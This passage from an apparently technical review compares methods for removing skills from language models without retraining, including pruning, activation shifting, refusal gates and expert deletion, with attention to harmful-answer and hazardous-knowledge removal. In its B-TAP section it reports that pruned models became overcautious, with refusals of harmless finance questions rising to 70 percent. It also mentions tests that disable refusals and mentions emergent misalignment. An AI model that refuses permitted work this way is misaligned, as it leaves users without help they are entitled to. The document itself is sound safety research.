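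The experiments used four families of models: Meta's OPT and Galactica, EleutherAI's Pythia, and RoBERTa, which fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. All the models were small by current standards, and the largest had just under 7 billion weights. The test was how often a model's top prediction for the next token (or the masked token, for RoBERTa) was correct.

In every family, accuracy on code fell faster than accuracy on general text. For OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, the trade-off was roughly this:

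| Loss of accuracy on general text | Loss of accuracy on code |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% |

The first 5 percent loss in general accuracy came with a 35 percent loss in code accuracy, while the next 15 percent came with only another 45. Pruning becomes less selective as it removes more neurons, as one would expect if it removes the most specialised ones first.

These losses are relative to the starting scores. The smaller OPT-1.3B, for example, starts with 70 percent of code tokens and 51 percent of general tokens right, so losses of 80 and 20 percent would leave it at 14 and 41 percent. The loss on code is severe, but the loss on general text is also large.

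Perplexity shows the same pattern. By the time OPT-6.7B's perplexity on general text had doubled, its perplexity on code had risen 64-fold. This means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the actual next token half as much probability as before on general text and one sixty-fourth as much on code.

Neither measure tests whether the model can still write a working program. Many tokens of code are spaces, line breaks and brackets, which a model can predict without solving any problem. A program can also fail because of one wrong token, so the model may have lost more programming ability than the drop in accuracy suggests. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code, but their experiment can't distinguish the two.

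They also tried to remove Python while keeping code in general. This was harder than removing code from general text, probably in part because programming languages have a lot in common. But the retain set covered all the languages in the collection, apparently including Python. If it did include Python, the method was protecting some of what it was supposed to delete.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

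Selective pruning can remove either feed-forward or attention neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots measured how selective each option was by the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text at any point during the 50 cuts.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
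| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward pruning was clearly more selective in three of the four models. For Pythia, the paper's text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective, but the table shows attention pruning ahead by 0.4 points. A second table, which uses a different accuracy measure and stops after 20 cuts, shows feed-forward pruning ahead by 38.7 to 37.4. These results suggest that the two kinds of neuron were about equally separable in Pythia.

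Deleting whole attention heads worked much worse. It produced a gap of only 15 to 19 points in OPT, Galactica and Pythia on the measure used in the second table. A head contains many neurons, so deleting it also removes the ones the model uses for general text.

Pythia was also trained without dropout, while the other three families used a rate of 10 percent. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots found that skills were easier to remove from the models trained with dropout. They had expected the opposite, because a network trained that way should keep spare copies of what it needs. They suggest that dropout makes each neuron more specific to a task, and cite an earlier finding that dropout suppresses superposition, which would have this effect.

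The better evidence that dropout makes neurons more specialised comes from comparing neurons within the same model. OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers, and the neurons there were more specialised than the attention neurons. But feed-forward neurons may be more specialised for reasons unrelated to dropout. Comparing Pythia with the other families gives weaker evidence, since they also differ in training data and in parts of their design. A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots propose adding dropout to the attention neurons during training to see whether they become more specialised too, but they have not done so.

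### The same method on newer models

In the OPT experiments, code ability declined fairly smoothly as pruning increased, but Llama-2-7B was more fragile. While using selective pruning to reduce toxic comments, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5 percent of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5 percent of its attention neurons with little harm. After a second cut of the same size, perplexity rose above 100,000 and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to zero. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model was no longer giving usable answers.

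This didn't happen when they pruned attention neurons alone. They suspect that pruning feed-forward neurons had deleted a few with very large activations. Such neurons affect layer normalisation, which rescales all the numbers representing a token, so removing one very large number changes the scale of all the others.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) met a similar problem in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* when they reran the method on Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b. In each run, they tried to remove one skill and keep the other, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K and short Python problems from MBPP. They scored solutions to problems instead of single-token predictions, which tests skill more directly.

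Selective pruning removed mathematics and kept code, but it failed to do the reverse. When Li and colleagues tried to remove code and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01 percent of their neurons, which is a few dozen in a model the size of Llama-3-8b.

They suggest that code and mathematics share neurons. This is plausible, and Onami and colleagues support it by listing many neurons in a Llama model that are important for seven tasks at once. But shared neurons alone don't explain why pruning so little would destroy the model's ability to write anything sensible. The result looks more like the collapse of Llama-2-7B, where pruning removed neurons that the model needs for all text.

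The ratio score can select neurons that are also highly active on the skill being kept. For example, if typical neurons have average activations below 1, a neuron that averages 100 on code and 10 on mathematics is among the most active on both. Its ratio of 10 still places it near the top for deletion. Orgad and colleagues use a rule that spares the top-ranked neurons for the retain set, so they would keep this neuron.

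The retain set may also have contributed. Pochinkov and Schoots protected a broad mixture of text, while Li and colleagues protected a single skill, so their score did not protect neurons that other kinds of text need. The failed run is therefore good evidence that selective pruning can break a modern model without warning, but weaker evidence that pruning cannot remove code from these models and keep mathematics.

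### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

Li and colleagues propose two alternatives that also need no training. The first, Neuron Adjust, is designed for neurons that have several functions. For example, they found two neurons in Gemma-2b that responded strongly to programming keywords and symbols but also to numbers. Neuron Adjust keeps such a neuron but changes its value when that value looks typical of the unwanted skill.

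The method runs the model on the forget and retain sets and records each neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into the nonlinear function. It then summarises each set by a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for the forget set, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the retain set. When the model is in use and a neuron has the value $v$, the method calculates how likely that value is under each distribution:

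$$p_f = \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_f, \sigma_f) \qquad p_r = \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r)$$

If $v$ fits the retain set at least as well, nothing changes. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, the method replaces it. The published formula simplifies to

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

The method calculates how many standard deviations $v$ is above the forget mean and sets the new value the same number of standard deviations below the retain mean. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the code mean, so the method would almost certainly replace it with −0.5. Li and colleagues added the flip to the other side of the mean as a penalty on top of the shift.

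They applied this to the 0.5 to 3 percent of neurons whose mean differed most between the two sets. Adjusting more neurons weakened the unwanted skill further and hardly affected MMLU scores, though it slightly reduced coding ability when they removed mathematics. Unlike selective pruning, the method could also remove coding ability without making the model produce nonsense.

### Refusing to answer

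Their second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons of a feed-forward layer together. For each prompt in the forget set, it records the layer's activations at the last token as one long vector. It then computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every entry, and draws a box around the means:

$$B_\alpha = \{\,u : \mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < u_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \ \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

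As the model generates text, the method checks whether the current activation vector lies in the box. If so, the model stops and returns a fixed message that the query is invalid.

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the box in standard deviations. In the last layer of Llama-3-8b, nearly all the mathematics prompts were inside at $\alpha = 15$. Between 15 and 20, the box held the mathematics prompts and none of the coding prompts, and above 20 a few coding prompts fell inside too. The box has to be this large because the vector has thousands of entries, and a single entry outside its range puts the whole vector outside the box.

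On most tasks, Key Space Detection reduced the unwanted skill by more than 80 percent and cost other skills and general knowledge less than 10 percent. Li and colleagues also used two boxes to block mathematics and code together in Llama-3-70b:

| | School mathematics | Python problems | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| With Key Space Detection | 8.1% | 0.5% | 64.8% |

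These numbers are much better than those for selective pruning, but they measure how well a skill is blocked, not whether it has been removed. Key Space Detection detects a type of prompt and blocks the answer, leaving every weight involved in solving the problem unchanged. As with the masks that isolate a task on request, anyone with access to the full model's weights still has the skill. The same is true of Neuron Adjust, which changes activations only while the model is running. Either method could still be useful to a company that serves a model from its own computers.

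The gate may also block only some mathematical questions. It probably responds to prompts that resemble school word problems. MMLU includes several mathematics subjects, so a gate that blocked all mathematical questions should have lowered the MMLU score by more than a tenth of a point.

The comparison between the methods also needs some caution. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report the best result, which hides how much the results vary. This matters especially for Neuron Adjust, which makes random choices as it runs. They also chose the box size so that Key Space Detection would match or beat Neuron Adjust at forgetting. Its lead in removing the unwanted skill is therefore partly a result of that choice, and the more informative result is how little it harmed the model's other skills.

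### Deleting experts

Mixture-of-experts models seem to offer a cleaner way to remove a skill, because a researcher could delete the experts that serve only that skill, if any exist.

Dong and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1 in a small experiment before their work on keeping a single domain. They took their lists of each layer's top 128 experts for mathematics, code and science, deleted the experts that appeared only on one field's list, and tested the model in all three fields.

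| Experts deleted | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Specific to mathematics | **67.3** | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Specific to code | 78.7 | **55.7** | 71.7 |
| Specific to science | 79.3 | 61.1 | **59.1** |

Each cut lowered scores mainly in the field it targeted. (The paper lists the drop in coding as 6.64 points, but the scores it reports differ by 7.64.) Scores in other fields rose or fell by about two points or less, which is small for tests like these, since the mathematics competition, for example, has only 30 problems.

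The deletion was selective, but it did not remove the skill, since the pruned model still solves two thirds of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. Most of the ability must lie in the experts that mathematics shares with code or science, or in parts of the model outside the experts. Dong and colleagues report no comparison with deleting the same number of experts at random, so some of each drop could be general damage, although the stable scores in the other two fields make that unlikely to be the main cause.

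A deeper cut has the opposite problem. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* deletes neurons inside the experts instead of whole experts. The score for neuron $i$ in expert $e$ is

$$I_i^e = \Bigl(\sum_t \bigl[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\bigr]^2\Bigr)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e\rVert_2$$

where $p^e(t)$ is the weight the router gives the expert for token $t$, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is its output vector. The experiment zeroed the top 10 percent of neurons for one domain in every layer of six models.

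The target skills disappeared almost completely. After the cut for code, no model solved more than 0.4 percent of the problems on either of two coding tests, though the best had scored above 90 percent before it. After the cuts for mathematics, no model solved more than 1.1 percent of school problems. Deleting 10 percent of the neurons at random never lowered any test score by more than 16 points, so the choice of neurons caused the collapse.

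But the experiments tested each pruned model only on the deleted domain. The score measures a neuron's importance for that domain without dividing by its importance elsewhere, so pruning also removes neurons that other domains need. In a slightly smaller selection, the top 6.25 percent, only 28 to 40 percent of the neurons selected for one domain were not selected for any other. The models that could no longer write code may have been unable to do much else. The result shows that the deleted domain needs these neurons, but not that other skills survive their removal.

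One test shows how a low or high score can mislead. Qwen1.5 answered 14.6 percent of a set of medical research questions correctly before pruning, and 46.4 percent after losing its most important medical neurons. The score rose without the model learning any medicine, because the original model answered "maybe" to nearly every question, while the pruned one mostly answered "yes" or "no", which were more often right.

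### Do experts form modules?

Router statistics can suggest that a group of experts serves a particular skill even when deleting the group shows that it doesn't. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) checks for this more carefully than the other studies. It groups a model's experts into families by their routing and specifies in advance which skill or language each family should serve. A family passes the test only if deleting it harms the predicted skill, spares the others, and has a larger effect than deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts.

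Of the apparent modules, only one family, for Arabic, passed once the experiment controlled for these alternatives. The experiment used a different model from DeepSeek-R1, with 128 experts per layer instead of 256, so it doesn't refute the result of Dong and colleagues. But it makes the missing random comparison in their experiment more of a concern.

Smaller deletions give mixed results. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert at one layer and found no reliable selective effect on the concept associated with that expert, perhaps because the rest of the model compensated. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) switched off the experts it had linked to individual facts. GLM-4.5-Air could then no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18 percent) correctly in any language. However, single facts may be easier to locate than a skill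 like programming.

### Moving knowledge into experts before deleting them

If a model's experts don't separate a skill well, a developer can train them to, though the pruning is then no longer training-free. The most thorough recent study of removal by deleting experts takes this approach, and it shows how much the deletion itself contributes. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks from three open models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

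REX adds eight new experts to every layer. Each is a copy of an existing expert that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Choosing experts only by their activity on hazardous text would mostly have picked general-purpose ones. REX then trains the model so that hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text is processed without them and can change only the old ones. Penalties also train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. After training, the developer deletes the new experts.

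A check on Intern-S2 shows that the training had moved some of the model's knowledge of hazardous biology into the new experts. With all its experts in place, the model correctly answered 79.4 percent of the questions on a hazardous biology test. Deleting the new experts lowered this to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of old experts at random lowered it only to 78.9 percent. General knowledge was the same after both deletions.

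That 64.3 percent is still far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so REX adds a cleanup step called RMU, an existing unlearning method. RMU trains some of the remaining weights so that hazardous text produces internal states pointing in a fixed random direction, while the states for general text stay nearly the same. Jin and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology, with MMLU in brackets.

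| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 (82.4) | 83.4 (85.0) | 78.9 (74.3) |
| Moving and deleting only | 62.9 (78.6) | 64.3 (82.3) | 70.2 (72.1) |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 (81.8) | 33.3 (84.5) | 48.5 (72.2) |
| Both | 32.4 (77.2) | 29.6 (81.0) | 33.6 (68.7) |

Moving the knowledge into new experts and deleting them removed between a sixth and a third of the original model's margin over guessing. The cleanup alone removed far more, and combining the two removed the most. The abstract reports that deleting the experts lowers the Qwen3.5 score by 48.4 points. Both models in that comparison had already had their other weights cleaned up, so the drop shows that the new experts can supply the knowledge when the rest of the model lacks it, but not that deletion alone would have removed that much.

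General knowledge declined unevenly across subjects. For the biology models, ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but account for 57 to 75 percent of the lost accuracy. In the remaining subjects, the finished models stayed within about three points of the originals.

REX copies the experts whose use on hazardous text most exceeds their use on general text. Before training, it scales down the originals so that they compete less with the new experts for hazardous text. Jin and colleagues say that setting the originals to zero would severely damage the model's general ability, which suggests that deleting even these experts without training would harm more than the hazardous skill.

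## Which capabilities can be separated, and why

Pruning removes some skills from some models but fails with others. Li and colleagues, for example, could use selective pruning to remove mathematics and keep code, but not the reverse. Such a failure may occur because the skill shares too many weights with other skills, because training mixed skills together more in that model than in others, or because the sample text represents the skill badly.

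Orgad and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they applied one pruning method to several capabilities and many models. They mainly targeted the ability to write harmful answers, such as hate speech or malware.

### Scoring weights by sign

Their method, B-TAP (short for Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), scores single weights. It uses the loss, a number that is low when the model gives an answer a high probability:

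$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \qquad I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss should change by about $-I$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, deleting the weight would make the answer more likely.

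Orgad and colleagues average this score over 412 harmful requests with harmful answers, and list the weights with the most negative scores. They then score the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because they want to protect any weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction. B-TAP deletes the weights that appear on the first list but not the second:

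$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the shares of the model's weights on the harmful and protected lists. The protected list was at least ten times as long as the harmful list. For Llama-3.1-8B, $q$ was 0.004 percent and $p$ was 0.07 percent. The final cuts deleted about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights, which suggests that most of the weights on Llama's harmful list were also on the protected list. So even for this target, many of the top-ranked weights also matter for ordinary tasks.

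### What the cut removed

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. A classifier scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers with specific, usable information. The table shows results for two of the models in a test designed to bypass their refusals.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
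| Harmfulness score | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Language and reasoning tests | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

Pruning reduced instruction following the most, partly because the pruned models had become too cautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2 percent to 70 percent. The Qwen models usually still answered but often apologised first.

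Orgad and colleagues repeated the test with refusals disabled to check whether pruning reduced the models' ability to write harmful answers or only made refusals more common. On requests from the same collection as the scoring data, the best cuts still reduced harmfulness by 82 to 95 percent and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

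The effect was weaker on a separate collection of requests. Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 0.46. Pruning clearly weakens the models' ability to give harmful answers, in addition to encouraging refusals, but it doesn't eliminate those answers.

### Do these particular weights matter?

Orgad and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they deleted random weights, with the same number per matrix and the same distribution of sizes as the weights B-TAP had removed. This changed neither the harmful answers nor the general test scores. The choice of weights therefore matters, although random deletion is a weak control when so few weights are removed.

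A stricter second control kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group on the list. This reduced harmful answers less than the original cut did, and the difference was larger in the Qwen models and in harder tests. In Llama, deleting the second group also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but no sharp boundary separates the weights that support harmful answers from the rest.

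The weights are also spread across many layers. Deleting only those in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half, never matched the effect of deleting all of them. In Llama, deleting those in one block of 16 of the 32 layers matched it, but none of the eight-layer blocks within that block came close.

Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. A harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and facts, and B-TAP is designed to spare the weights that ordinary tasks need, so a model that keeps only the selected weights collapses. The claim of necessity also needs some qualification, because pruning made harmful answers rarer but did not eliminate them, and further training brought many of them back.

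### The contrast with factual knowledge

To test whether B-TAP could remove any capability this cleanly, Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge. They had each of the three models answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, used those answers to score the weights, and pruned many different amounts, with the same procedure for protecting ordinary abilities. As factual accuracy fell, the harmfulness score fell roughly in proportion. No setting removed much of the knowledge while leaving the ability to write harmful answers intact.

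This is the study's most important result for removing arbitrary skills. The models and method were the same and only the target changed, so the clean removal of harmful answers doesn't show that pruning can remove other capabilities cleanly.

But the experiment doesn't show that factual knowledge is inseparable from all other abilities either. It compared factual accuracy with only one other ability, which may also depend on facts, since the classifier gives higher scores to answers with specific information. A model that forgot many facts would write less useful harmful answers even if its grammar and logic were intact. The ordinary instructions may also have protected some of the factual knowledge that pruning was meant to remove, because some of them probably require facts to answer.

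The lists of top-ranked weights for harmful answers and for TriviaQA had almost no weights in common, yet deleting the TriviaQA weights damaged both abilities. A small overlap between two such lists is therefore poor evidence that the skills can be separated.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for why factual knowledge behaves this way in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They also edited a model without retraining it, but deleted directions (fixed combinations of weights) instead of single weights. They ranked the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along a direction. When curvature is averaged over about 20 million tokens, it is high for directions that many texts use and low for those that only a few use.

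To find the directions, they collected the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output. The main patterns of variation in the gradients are vectors $u_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$, and those in the activations are vectors $v_j$ with strengths $\mu_j$. The matrix can then be written as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

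Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. The edit didn't target any skill, so it shows which abilities depend on rarely used directions.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
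| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, while its accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed. The model could also reason correctly through a school mathematics problem and then get the sum wrong. In one example, it followed the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

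These results suggest that factual knowledge is a large collection of separate items, each relying on directions that little else uses. If so, a score averaged over 1,000 unrelated questions would be low for a weight that only one fact needs. The highest-ranked weights would be those that many questions share, which other abilities probably need too. Harmful answers on different subjects appear to have more in common, so averaging would work better for them. A single fact might then be easy to delete even though factual knowledge as a whole is not.

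### Other capabilities

Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B correctly labelled 99 percent of harmful requests before pruning and none afterwards. They describe its other abilities as largely intact. Its TriviaQA accuracy fell by only three points, but its average score on language and reasoning tests fell from 0.66 to 0.51. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no way to remove this ability selectively, because factual accuracy and the coherence of the model's text declined along with it.

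Another target was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice in a narrow area, such as medicine, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers trained a copy of the model on the advice and used its answers to choose which weights to delete. They deleted those weights from the original model, then trained it on the same advice. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice, but the bad behaviour spread less to other questions. One of these prunings significantly lowered Qwen2.5-14B's coding scores, so the damage to other skills depended on the target here too.

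Some capabilities may be separable only by methods that don't delete weights. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue in *SCALPEL* that a capability is spread across many components, each of which also serves other capabilities. They trained small changes to the matrices of a Llama model with one billion weights until it could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task. A penalty kept the changes from affecting how the model handled general text. They targeted five capabilities, including translation and moral reasoning, and checked for damage to others on 24 tasks. They report that the method removed the targeted capabilities and preserved general ones. These results show that a capability can be separated from others, but not that pruning could do it, because the method requires training.

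### How alignment training changes separability

Recognition of harmful requests was separable in one model but not in another, so separability can't depend on the capability alone. Orgad and colleagues think that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, makes harmful answers easier to remove. They compared the same models before and after this training. Among cuts that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most five points, the best reduced harmfulness by 48 percent in Llama-3.1-8B before alignment training and by 92 percent after it.

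The untuned Qwen models were an exception, with reductions of over 93 percent. But these models already refused or cautioned against 40 to 48 percent of harmful requests, so a plausible explanation is that their original training data included examples of refusals, though the experiment can't confirm this.

The best evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that kept the loss of TriviaQA accuracy within a fixed limit. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals only in the last three versions.

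| Training stage | Refusals possible, 5 points lost | Refusals disabled, 5 points lost | Refusals disabled, 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 37% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 46% | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 70% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, much of pruning's apparent success came from refusals and vanished when they were disabled. Preference training, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, was the first stage after which pruning could sharply reduce harmful answers without relying on refusals.

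The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct support this pattern. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. With refusals disabled, pruning that lowered its TriviaQA score by ten points achieved a reduction of only 40 percent, compared with 97 percent for the aligned Llama model.

However, preference training may not be the cause, because each later version of OLMo had also received more training of other kinds. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is needed. A ten-point loss on TriviaQA is nearly a quarter of OLMo's original accuracy, since the model answered only 43 to 45 percent of the questions correctly before pruning.

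Alignment training might make harmful answers separable because preference training rewards a model for treating them differently from other answers. Training a model only to continue text provides no such incentive. Some weights may therefore come to matter for harmful answers but not for others. Ordinary training provides much less incentive to separate programming from other skills, so the success with harmful answers may be a poor guide to how well pruning could remove programming.

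Separability also depends on model size. In tests on four sizes of Qwen2.5, pruning could not separate harmful answers from factual accuracy in the model with 1.5 billion weights. It could in the model with 7 billion, but with a significant loss of accuracy. Separation was best in the two largest models.

### Entangled representations

Two skills are entangled when they rely on the same internal structures. *CLUE* (2025) looks for these structures directly by finding the neurons and connections that matter most for the forget set and for the retain set. It turns each group into a set of logical conditions, then solves both sets together to sort the neurons into three types: neurons that affect only the forget set, neurons that affect only the retain set, and conflict neurons, which affect both. Neuron 3 in the earlier six-neuron example would be a conflict neuron.

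Many researchers have assumed that entanglement makes unlearning harder, but comparing existing models can't settle this because they differ in many other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the assumption in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six small models on the same Wikipedia articles while varying how separate biology was from other subjects.

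In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons were reserved for biology. During the special training, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, which were switched off for a tenth of the other articles. One model received none of this training, and the others received it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of their training steps. More of this training increased the distance between a model's internal states for biology and those for other subjects, on three different measures.

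Wybitul and colleagues then used three standard unlearning methods to remove biology from every model. They compared the damage to other subjects at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With the third, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the results for different models overlapped.

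The experiment shows that two models can learn the same knowledge from the same data and still differ in how cleanly that knowledge can be removed. However, the special training may have changed more than entanglement, a limitation noted in the study. The models also had only 254 million weights, and all three unlearning methods involve further training, so the size of the effect might differ for pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes skills easier to remove, which would be another way for training to affect separability, but these studies include no equally direct test of it.

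### Compensation after a deletion

A skill can also survive a cut because the rest of the model offsets part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, which made up for part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so a model can compensate like this even if no parts were disabled during its training.

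Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads and on ordinary text. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Their measure compares the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution to it:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

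Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

By one estimate, layer normalisation accounts for perhaps 30 percent of a model's compensation for a removed attention head. Removing the head's output usually shrinks the vector that represents the token, so normalisation scales up whatever remains. Another part of the compensation comes from a small number of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

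*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of cancellation explains most of what looks like repair. In an invented example, one neuron adds 4 points to the right answer, and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 1.5. Deleting the first neuron removes both the 4 points and the subtraction, so the answer loses only 2.5. The later neuron is following the same rule as before, though the smaller loss makes it look as if another part of the model has compensated.

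They tested this on four models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). If the later parts were backups that switch on after a loss, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. If they react in proportion, it should follow a straight line:

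$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the component reacts to the signal. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths. Ahmad and colleagues examined only a narrow kind of task and chose components whose output favours or suppresses words for true and false, so these proportions don't describe the whole model.

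If they are right, a gradient score should include much of this compensation for a small cut, because the gradient passes through all the later layers and captures their proportional reactions. A score based only on activation size, like the one Pochinkov and Schoots used, includes none of it, so it could rank a neuron highly even though deleting that neuron would do little. A removal experiment may therefore give disappointing results because the neurons were poorly chosen rather than because the skill is inseparable.

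### The examples that stand for a capability

The apparent separability of a capability also depends on the examples chosen to represent it. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict which examples would be hard to unlearn. They worked mainly with facts about invented authors. For each fact, they found its circuit, the set of connections between the model's components that matter most for the answer. They then compared it with two reference circuits, one from examples that were easy to unlearn and one from examples that were hard:

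$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

Here $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the circuit's similarities to the easy and hard references. A fact with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ has a difficulty of $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, which makes it fairly easy.

The table shows the average results of four unlearning methods on the standard forget set and on sets chosen for their predicted difficulty. Higher scores are better in both columns.

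| Forget set | Success in forgetting | Performance on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 |
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 |

Changing the examples changed the success of forgetting by 17 points, even though the examples were all the same kind of fact. The easy facts relied more on a small set of connections in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones relied on a wider range of connections, many of them close to the output.

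The difficulty score is not fully independent of unlearning, because Cheng and colleagues had to run unlearning to find the examples for the two reference circuits. The score also correlated weakly and negatively (−0.27) with an existing measure of difficulty, so researchers don't yet agree on which examples are hard. The experiments used methods that retrain the model, so they don't show how much the choice of examples would affect pruning.

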